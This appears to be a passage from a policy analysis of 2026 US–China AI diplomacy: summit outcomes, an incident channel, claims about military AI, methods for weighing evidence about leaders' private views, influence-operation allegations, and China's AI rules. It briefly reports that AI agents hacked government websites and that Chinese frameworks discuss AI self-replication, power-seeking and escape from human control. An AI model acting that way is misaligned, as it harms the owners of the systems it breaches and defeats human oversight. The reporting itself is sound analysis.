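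Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. Late on the 25th, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. China's list of results appeared the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a Xinhua report on the PLA's news site, China Military. The table compares that list with the American points quoted by Berkowitz and in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

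| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The list says "AI" and mentions no change of name |
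| Military crises | Not among the points on AI | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" |
| Human control of AI | Not among the points on AI | Xi asked for it in the talks, but it is not among the eight agreed results |

The two accounts describe the dialogue and the channel so similarly that officials had probably negotiated the wording. This makes the dialogue and the channel the best-supported results of the summit. Neither limits what a company or an army may build, and the accounts don't mention a slowdown.

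According to Stan, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network in the same way, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government. But the company would have to notice the break-in and tell Washington first. Neither government said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz points out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

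Amodei's September essay had included a sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing. Both governments took up this part of his plan, the exchange of warnings, but left aside the proposal to slow down. OpenAI also called for secure channels between governments in the week of the summit, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

The evidence for the military memorandum is weaker. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, credits both governments with speeding up work on military crisis communications, but attributes the memorandum itself only to China's foreign ministry. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* does the same. The Chinese list places the memorandum after its eight numbered results and does not connect it to AI. An agreement on crisis communication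 could help after an AI malfunction or a collision between ships, but it would not be an agreement about AI weapons.

Chinese officials reported some things that were not on their own list. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to China Military's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) instead describes this as a proposal Xi made to Trump.

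Wang also said that China took "fairness", one of the three principles both governments had agreed should govern their relations, to include "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". On that reading, American chip controls designed to preserve a lead in AI would break the principle. Trump told reporters the next day that he intended to keep the lead, so the White House clearly did not share that reading.

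Trump also said that day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and estimated its lead over China at one to two years, according to CBS News. By Amodei's reasoning, a lead that long would give American companies time for extra safety work, but Trump treated it as a reason to share less with China. Stan reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

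Beijing was more enthusiastic, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, in its reply to Amodei, the foreign ministry had insisted that the UN should be the main channel. The ministry evidently did not see dialogue with Washington as a substitute for the UN.

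### Whether China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is"

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on social media before the summit that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." The article also reports that Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure "the development of AI is always under human control".

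It is unclear what Trump meant. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* took the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, and saw "some openness to setting boundaries" in Xi's words. If Trump did mean that he opposed guardrails, Xi said nothing in public to support him. Xi asked for human control in his opening speech and again in the talks, and his government had been calling for international rules since 2023.

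Xi did not propose any specific rules or safeguards either, according to EdexLive's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping place superintelligence and human control over AI*. Trump could therefore have come to believe from private conversations that China would not press him to restrict American companies. He and Xi had spoken by phone several times since his second term began, and nobody has published a transcript. In that case, the claim would be a guess about what Xi would demand rather than a description of China's policy.

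The claim is wrong on chips. China wanted the United States to loosen its export controls, so it did not want American AI policy to stay exactly as it was. After the summit, Trump explained why he would not slow down by saying "they want to stop our progress", according to CBS News. If "they" meant the Chinese, this contradicted what he had said a few days earlier, but he may have meant Americans who wanted a slowdown.

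### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went further than the September texts, which promised only an exchange of views. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

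Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two governments' accounts are harder to compare this time because China published a readout and the White House apparently did not. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* both noted the lack of an American readout. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release dated 19 November, promotes a television interview Trump gave in Shenzhen and is not a readout. The American account therefore consists mainly of remarks Trump and Bessent made to journalists after flying home.

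In the Chinese account, a Xinhua summary carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Straits Times reports that, according to China's readout, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI. CNA reports that the readout did not mention chips.

Bessent gave a much more specific version, telling the American channel CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his words next to Xinhua's, which do not mention military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)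 also attributes the agreement to Bessent alone.

If Bessent was right, this commitment was far broader than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, and was the closest the two leaders had come to a limit on autonomous weapons. But the two halves of his statement conflict, so an officer trying to follow the agreement would not know whether a drone could choose its own target. It could not if people must be involved in every military decision, but it might be allowed to if the ban on autonomy covers only "major" actions, depending on whether a single strike counts as major.

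Bessent's claim is plausible. China's defence ministry had said since March that weapon systems must be under human control, so Xi could easily have agreed with the general idea. But only one side has made the claim, and not in a government document. Bessent is also the Treasury secretary and does not command any troops, and the American delegation in Geneva was resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that same week. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

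### "Minimum guardrails"

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, made the result sound more definite. It reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but put "minimum guardrails" in quotation marks without saying who had used the phrase.

Global Times's version of the Chinese account does not contain the word "guardrails" or anything as definite. There was no American readout to compare with the report. The nearest match is a remark Trump made at a Washington press conference on 20 November, a day after BigGo Finance published its article. He said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us."

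KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. But he was talking about guardrails that the two countries would create later, and he did not say what they would restrict or when officials would negotiate them. The Chinese readout does not support the report of "minimum guardrails". Trump's later remarks support it only partly, because he claimed an agreement to write guardrails and did not call them minimum.

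Chinese state media did not confirm even this weaker claim. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported only that Trump had said the two countries could work together on safeguards. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in the article, thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Amodei had proposed much the same combination in September, and the Chinese press had attacked him for it. This time the newspaper's tone was friendly, perhaps because the president was proposing it and Beijing still hoped he would restrain officials who wanted tighter chip controls.

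Despite his apparent change of mind, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the APEC meeting on 19 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News. He may see no contradiction, because joint guardrails with China would involve two governments and no international body. China wants the UN to have the central role, so the two governments could agree on a safeguard and still disagree about who should oversee it.

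Putin was also in Shenzhen and met Trump and Xi on the same day. The three leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' summary of the declaration does not mention AI. Trump described the AI guardrails as a matter for the United States and China only, so Russia had no announced part in them.

### The dialogue planned for November

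Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of November, but it is unclear whether officials met separately from the Shenzhen summit. By early December neither government seems to have announced such a session or named any delegates. Bessent had said on 10 November that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. He and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat with Trump at the start of that meeting, but this does not make them delegates to a dialogue on AI.

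The talks may not have begun by 11 November, although the headline of Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) could suggest they had. In the speech it quotes, Bessent said the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue", which could refer only to the agreement in September. He also said the two countries "are establishing" the channel for incidents, which suggests it was not yet working. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the channel is working.

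There is no public sign that the American or Chinese military took part in an AI session in November. Officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), they reviewed how well both sides were following their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and agreed on the agenda for a 2027 working group meeting. The newspaper's account, which relies on China's defence ministry, does not mention AI.

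The PLA met the Americans in Shanghai, so the lack of military talks on AI in late 2026 can't be explained by a refusal to meet at all. The PLA may still have been refusing to discuss AI, as it had before 2022, but it is also possible that the Pentagon did not ask again, or that the two sides preferred to leave AI to the Treasury and the vice premier. Neither military seems to have announced that it has signed the crisis memorandum promised in September.

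Some analysts expected slow progress. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News after the Washington summit that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said after Shenzhen that meetings between the leaders would not substantively change the relationship, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could say what the guardrails are and whether they apply to the two countries' armed forces.

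## How claims about private deliberations can be checked

Bessent's account of what Xi agreed to in Shenzhen is typical of the evidence about what foreign leaders privately think. One person who was in or near the room gives an account that nobody else confirms. Western arguments about restraint rely heavily on such claims because official statements from Beijing and Moscow are guarded.

To be checkable, a claim needs to name a person or an institution, a date and a view specific enough to be wrong. In the claim "China is worried about AI", "China" could mean Xi, a ministry or a dozen professors. The worry could be about machines escaping control or about chatbots insulting the Communist Party, and someone who worries about AI may still want to build it quickly.

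### Where such claims come from

Leaked and internal papers come closest to the private deliberations, because they were written for colleagues. China Digital Times' *AI Assists Chinese External Propaganda* (2025) describes papers from GoLaxy, a company founded by an institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to these papers, GoLaxy had collected data on 117 members of the US Congress. Its employees knew what the company did, but not necessarily what its government clients thought, and contractors have reason to exaggerate their achievements. A leaker can also release only the most damaging pages or forge others. Historians can check Soviet leaders' motives in archives that opened after the Cold War, but the Chinese Communist Party's files on AI are closed. PLA journals are a partial substitute, though their contributors know outsiders can read them.

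Officials who give their names, as Gregory Allen did in describing the PLA's refusals to discuss AI, risk their reputations if a colleague contradicts them. But they usually have a policy or a deal to defend. An American official also knows only what Xi told the Americans, not what he later told the Politburo, the party's top leadership.

Unnamed officials may know more than named ones, and a Chinese official may have no safe way to speak except anonymously. But readers can't judge the access or motives of someone they can't identify, and an official may leak to test an idea or hurt a rival. Two newspapers that cite "people familiar with the matter" may be relying on the same person.

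Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, but they usually publish conclusions without the evidence, and they work for governments that have policies to justify. Before the 2003 invasion, American agencies concluded that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. They relied largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up.

Participants in unofficial dialogues, where experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments, are a better source on what Chinese experts think than on what Chinese leaders think. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes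 of having "personally observed" that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading.

Xiao is a direct witness to what those experts said. But people who attend such meetings mostly care about the subject already, so their agreement is weak evidence of how common the concern is in either government. Organisers want the meetings to continue, so they have an interest in calling them useful. Chinese participants may also stay close to the official line when foreigners are listening.

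Chinese scholars are more informative when they go beyond the official position. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic" and advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues". Chinese spokesmen rarely go into such detail. Sun's remarks show what a well-connected scholar can propose in public, but not whether the PLA agrees.

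Former officials sometimes get much closer to top leaders. Henry Kissinger warned Xi about the catastrophic risks of AI in Beijing in July 2023, according to The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024), and American technology executives later held informal meetings with Chinese counterparts. Outsiders can learn from this account what Xi heard but not what he concluded.

Party study sessions and guides for cadres (party officials) give instructions rather than record debate. Their writers know what the leadership wants officials to repeat, which makes the texts strong evidence of the party line but also means they hide disagreement. They are also easy to quote selectively, because most Chinese policy texts on AI endorse both development and security. The commentary in CSIS's translation collection *Chinese Assessments of AI* describes the two aims as both reinforcing and competing with each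 other.

Budgets are harder to fake than speeches, but the same spending can serve several purposes. The Economist reported that a Chinese state body had begun to fund research on aligning AI with human values. The motive could be fear of runaway AI. It could also be a wish for chatbots that follow the party's values, since regulators already grade algorithms on their compliance with socialist values. Secret military spending doesn't appear in published budgets.

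### Five tests

The most useful check is to trace a claim back to whoever first made it. Xi's supposed attack on a "Cold War playbook", for example, was actually a newspaper editorial. The original source may have had no access to the government in question, or may have said something much weaker than the headline.

The next step is to count the independent sources for a claim. Two sources are independent only if one could have been right while the other was wrong, so ten articles based on one interview count as one source, as do two officials who attended the same briefing.

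Checking the original language often settles what a speaker meant, as it did with the foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering". The word 安全 (anquan), which means both "safety" and "security", is a recurring difficulty in Chinese texts on AI. An English translator has to choose one meaning, and the choice can make a policy against hackers sound like a policy against AI escaping human control.

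Readers can also check a claim by asking what an outsider would see if it were false. Xi would probably call for human control of AI whether or not AI worried him, because he gives up nothing by saying it and the phrase appeals to foreign governments. His saying it is therefore weak evidence of private fear.

The last test is whether the government has given up something it values in a way that fits the claim. If its leaders privately want to slow AI, they might hold back a profitable model, let inspectors into a laboratory or cancel a weapon. Even then, they may have acted for another reason, such as censorship or a shortage of chips.

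### A worked example in odds

Suppose a magazine reports that a government's leaders privately favour a slowdown. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

A reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the claim is true, which means odds of 3 to 7. The reader then estimates that the magazine would run such a report 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, since rumours circulate either way. The report is therefore 1.5 times likelier if the claim is true. This figure is called the likelihood ratio, and the rule is to multiply the odds by it:

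new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds after it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 3 : 7 | 30% |
| Magazine report | 1.5 | 4.5 : 7 | 39% |
| Another outlet's reprint | 1 | 4.5 : 7 | 39% |
| Independent evidence | 4 | 18 : 7 | 72% |

The reprint adds no evidence because the other outlet would have copied the report whether it was right or wrong. A reader who mistook three reprints for independent reports would multiply by 1.5 four times instead of once and reach 68%, almost as high as the estimate based on the independent evidence.

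The absence of an expected action is also evidence. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that leaders who favour a slowdown would delay a major AI project within a year, and a 10% chance that other leaders would. The chance of no delay is then 50% for the first group and 90% for the second, so a year without a delay has a likelihood ratio of 50/90, or about 0.56. The odds that the leaders favour a slowdown fall from 18:7 to 10:7, and the probability falls from 72% to 59%.

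The weak point is the likelihood ratio, which the reader has to guess. Writing the guess down at least lets someone who disagrees say which number is wrong.

### The Economist on Xi and the "doomers"

In August 2024 The Economist asked whether Xi was a "doomer", someone who believes that unchecked AI threatens humanity's existence. It reported that the party was listening to scientists with this fear, including Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing award for computer science, and Xue Lan, who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance. In the magazine's view, Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took them seriously came at the third plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee in July 2024.

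Its main evidence is the plenum's resolution, which the party published. Carnegie Endowment (2024) quotes the English version, which calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese version is one short clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The word 安全 can mean safety or security. The Economist took it to mean AI's potential to endanger humans, but it could equally cover hacking. Carnegie was more cautious. It saw mounting evidence that China shared Western concerns about AI safety, but also major open questions about what exactly those concerns were.

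Xi headed the group that drafted the resolution, so its words have his authority. But the resolution also lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should promote.

The magazine's second text, a study guide for cadres, is stronger evidence. It tells officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and warns that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind". A leadership indifferent to the danger would be less likely to approve that language than a clause in a long resolution. But the evidence of Xi's personal involvement is weaker, because The Economist writes that he "is said to have personally edited" the guide without indicating who said so. Officials could also follow the guide by adding safety tests without slowing AI development.

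The article's only other evidence about Xi himself is a June 2024 letter in which he praised Yao's work on AI, but he could admire that work without sharing Yao's fears.

The article comes closest to private deliberation in its account of a dispute among Chinese regulators. The industry ministry wanted developers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners favoured speed. Most security officials thought falling behind America was the bigger risk. If this account is right, the people who feared AI most were losing the argument in most of the agencies concerned. The Economist names no source for these positions, but it points to a visible result: a national AI law planned for 2024 disappeared from the government's agenda. In July 2026 writers in PLA Daily were still asking for a dedicated AI law. That is consistent with a long deadlock, but the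 government could also have dropped the bill for more routine reasons.

The article also includes a checkable prediction by Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who expected China to create an AI safety institute. According to MIRI, China had one by mid-2025, with Yao, Xue and Yi Zeng among its leaders. This fits the claim that the worried scientists had influence. But creating the institute was a smaller commitment than restricting advanced research, which The Economist raised as a possibility, and Beijing may have wanted the institute partly as a counterpart to the American and British ones.

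*To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion*, a commentary in Australia's The Strategist, gives a different account of Xi's intentions. It argues that he wants AI to develop quickly and cites signs that the leadership may loosen its controls. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy alternates between control and growth, depending on how the leadership sees China's technological and economic position. If so, a text from July 2024 is poor evidence of what Xi thought two years later. The Economist itself later published *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*, whose title suggests a different emphasis.

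The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* is mostly about the Chinese public, which it describes as much more optimistic about AI than people in the West. Ordinary people's enthusiasm for AI video tools is weak evidence of what the party's leader thinks, so the article is a less direct rebuttal than it seems.

The published texts are good evidence that the party treated AI as a safety problem by 2024, but weak evidence that Xi personally agreed with the scientists who fear AI could cause human extinction, and even weaker evidence that he wanted to slow frontier AI.

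### The allegation that foreign states encourage opposition to AI

On 23 July 2026 Trump said that "other nations are trying to get us to slow down" and were "spending a lot of money on propaganda", according to The New Republic's *Clip & Save*. He was talking about opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers used to train and run AI. If he was right, the spending would be evidence of what those governments privately think, because a government that pays to slow American AI presumably expects to gain from the delay. That would support the prediction that rivals would exploit Western restraint.

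Trump was not consistent about it:

- On 4 June a journalist asked whether he was concerned that China was funding the movement against data centres, and he answered "No, I'm not worried about it" (Ommcom News' *Trump Dismisses Concerns On China Backing Opposition To Data Centre Projects* (2026)). Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026) treated the same remarks as a denial, but Trump also said that the two countries "do things" to each other.
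- On 31 August he wrote that China "could not be happier" about the movement. The Straits Times' *China ‘could not be happier’* (2026) noted that he did not repeat the allegation that China was behind it.
- On 14 September, in his "SICK conspiracy" post, which also covered data centres, he said that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*).

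China can be pleased about a protest that it did not start, so Trump's clearest version of the allegation is the one from July. He gave no evidence for it in the remarks quoted. He may have had evidence from the secret intelligence he sees as president, but he also had a political motive to blame foreigners, because data centres had become a difficult issue for him before the midterm elections.

The allegation had been circulating since the spring, mostly among people with a stake in AI or computing. In mid-May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which lobbies for the cryptocurrency industry, accused Chinese state media of campaigning against American data centres. Its examples included a CGTN video and a China Daily article, which the two outlets had published openly under their own names. On 4 June Republican leaders of a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on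 foreign influence. The next day, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups were blaming China-linked bots. The people making the allegation had reasons to want it to be true, though that doesn't prove it false.

The best evidence comes from a takedown report, in which a company describes accounts it has banned. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China. The members of one group were probably employees of a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other group produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs and technology policy. It used terms associated with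 China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution it belonged to.

OpenAI had unusually good access because it could read the operators' prompts and the internal work reports they had asked ChatGPT to polish. It also had a reason to exaggerate the threat, since it builds data centres and competes with Chinese companies. Yet it reported that most of the posts got little or no response, and it put the activity in the lowest category of its scale for such campaigns. These findings are more credible because they weaken OpenAI's own warning.

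On 27 August the social network X announced that it had found 200 accounts posting about AI and energy policy within a suspected Chinese network of 200,000, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies online disinformation, searched archived posts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers." By then, X's announcement had received 3.2 million views.

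OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, and the accounts it identified had been active the previous winter. The two companies were probably describing the same campaign, so their disclosures should not count as separate discoveries.

Research on state media covers more countries but provides weaker evidence. *Whose AI?* (Roth, 2026) reports that Alethea, an American company that sells analysis of online threats, counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) examines Alethea's examples and finds that nearly all of them repeated or reworked material by American journalists and researchers, often for audiences outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". State media would probably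 cover an embarrassing American dispute whether or not their governments wanted to slow American AI.

The claims about secret funding have fared worst when checked. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned in Utah, claimed that "hundreds of millions of dollars" in foreign money was behind his opponents. According to Reader Supported News' *Amid Data Center Protests*, the tax filings his firm cited showed tens of thousands of dollars in foreign-linked donations that could have gone towards the campaign. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reported that one of the groups he accused had total revenue of about $200,000 in 2024. O'Leary later said he had no evidence for his claims that the organisers were working for China.

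Senator Tom Cotton made the more specific accusation that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of a network of left-wing groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, quotes Cotton's letter, which also complained that prosecutors had not charged anyone in the network with failing to register as a foreign agent. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that groups in this network had turned their attention to data centres and helped to block them in one or two places. That is the strongest reason not to dismiss foreign influence altogether, but the money came from a private businessman, and Cotton's claim that the Chinese government was ultimately funding the network needs separate evidence.

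Official bodies had confirmed little by the autumn. The Western Journal's *Congressmen Allege 'Foreign Influence Campaigns' Are Behind Data Center Revolt* reported that in June the FBI would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and that no federal agency had reached a verified conclusion. On 16 September the Justice Department reminded the public that existing law requires foreign agents to register. The text in The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* applies to people who act at a foreign government's "direction or control" and does not accuse any opponent of AI, though Klippenstein read it as a threat against anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals. A week later two House Republicans made another allegation, asking the tax authorities to look into non-profits that they suspected of helping a Chinese campaign, according to Nomani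 and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*.

The evidence supports a narrow version of Trump's claim, that some people in China, probably working for provincial governments, tried to stir up anger about data centres and failed. It does not show that Xi or the central government ordered the effort, or give reason to think that foreigners created the opposition. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had halted some 1,800 data centre projects, said that "none of that has anything to do with China", a remark reported in the state-run Global Times' *Texas governor rejects X's claim of Chinese influence in US data‑center debate* (2026). Linvill could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but he saw no need for them, since the Americans complaining about data centres were real people expressing their own opinions.

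The allegation has even less to do with pausing or pacing frontier AI. The operators OpenAI described wrote about electricity bills and tariffs, not about halting training runs. Beijing's newspapers also attacked Amodei's essay as a plot against China, which is odd if Beijing wanted to encourage the American slowdown proposals. The attacks don't rule out secret approval, because open praise might have discredited the essay in Washington.

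### Claims from 2026 about what governments privately want

Several people made claims in 2026 that could be read as reports of private views in Beijing, Moscow or the PLA. The table grades each claim as evidence of what the government or military privately thinks about slowing or limiting AI, not of its public position.

| Claim | Who made it, and their access | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| China also wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Trump, who had spoken with Xi several times | Weak: ambiguous, and wrong about chip controls |
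| Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI | Bessent, who sat in at the start of the Shenzhen meeting | Moderate on what Xi may have told the Americans, weak on what he thinks |
| Chinese experts share American experts' concerns about AI | Xiao, who has met them in unofficial dialogues | Good for the experts, weak for the government |
| China needs room to develop military AI | Jin Liang of Beijing Daily, a journalist with no stated access to the decision | Weak |
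| The PLA should build military agents faster, with safety valves | Three authors in PLA Daily | Weak: a permitted opinion, which may or may not reflect internal debate |
| Attempts to slow AI will fail | Dmitriev, who has access to Putin | Weak: a public post that may be a sales pitch |

None of these claims rests on a leaked or internal document, and none describes a meeting at which Chinese or Russian officials considered a slowdown. Bessent's claim comes closest, because he was present for at least part of the conversation, but it concerns weapons, not the pace of AI development.

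Outside analysts can make sensible guesses about private deliberations without access to them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that China and the United States both want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". Her view fits both countries' public conduct, but she was interpreting that conduct and did not claim to know what officials say in private.

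Open disagreement inside China is easier to find. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes academics, engineers and commentators who question the enthusiasm of advisers who see AI as a cure for China's economic problems. They published their doubts, so these are not evidence of a secret debate. Scepticism about AI's economic promise is also different from fear of its power. An official who expects AI to disappoint has less reason either to race for it or to negotiate a pause.

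## What governments did after the proposals

Rules, contracts and weapons are better evidence than speeches of whether a government is holding its AI back. But a rule issued days after a Western proposal may not be a response to it, because officials may have spent years preparing the rule. The table lists five acts by China and Russia, each with the most recent earlier proposal to restrain AI.

| Act | Date | Most recent proposal | Interval |
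|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft rules on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | Pause letter | About two weeks |
| Russian law on large foundation models | 8 July 2026 | Text of a superintelligence treaty | About eight months |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Amodei's September essay | Two days |
| Chinese draft export controls on AI | 16 October 2026 | Amodei's September essay | About five weeks |
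| Putin's plan to extend Russia's AI strategy | 26 November 2026 | Amodei's November essay | Under a month |

There is good evidence that work on the chatbot rules and the safety framework began before the proposals, although by date alone these two look most like replies.

### Chatbot rules and the filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the draft rules of April 2023. They would have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and the output to reflect "the core values of socialism". Meyer (2023), in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, noted that China proposed these limits on itself just after opponents of the pause letter, such as Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had said that a pause would only benefit China.

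The letter probably did not cause the draft, and Meyer did not say that it had. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) attributes the draft to the popularity of ChatGPT. The regulator had also been working towards control of chatbots for years. The draft covered almost the same ground as Chinese rules on synthetic text, images and video, which officials had completed on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Those rules grew out of a fear of deepfakes, and an earlier set came from the party's anger in 2017 at news apps whose algorithms chose what people read.

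One clause, which required all training data to comply with the government's information controls, could have slowed Chinese developers considerably. Early Chinese models built on foreign open-source models, which had been trained on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia that contain material censored in China. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, the clause would have set companies back by months. Three months after the draft, the regulator issued a final version that Sheehan calls "significantly less restrictive". Beijing thus softened a rule that could have caused a delay not much shorter than the one proposed in the pause letter.

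The final rules require companies to register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of 2025, 748 services had registered, according to Charles Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026). Another 435 applications that use registered models had gone through a separate filing. An applicant submits a self-assessment of more than 100 pages on where its training data came from, how the model performs on tests covering 31 safety risks, and what the company will do if the model produces forbidden output. Regulators can fine a company that skips registration, suspend its operations or have its product removed from app stores.

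This is real self-restraint and can delay a product, but it does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may train one. A laboratory can build a model of any size and use it internally without offering it to the public. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. Hajdari notes that the reviews do not cover changes made after release.

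Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms under the registration system. Unlike Amodei's plan, the system also gives no outside evaluator a continuing right to monitor a model while a company trains it.

### The safety framework of September 2026

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. This is the danger that had changed Amodei's mind. The framework calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it.

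The framework runs to about 130 pages with its English translation, too long to have been written in two days. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released it at the opening of the national cybersecurity week and had published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 version also came out at that year's event in mid-September, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025). The earlier versions already covered the fear of losing control. The 2024 version considered AI that copies itself and seeks power, and the 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

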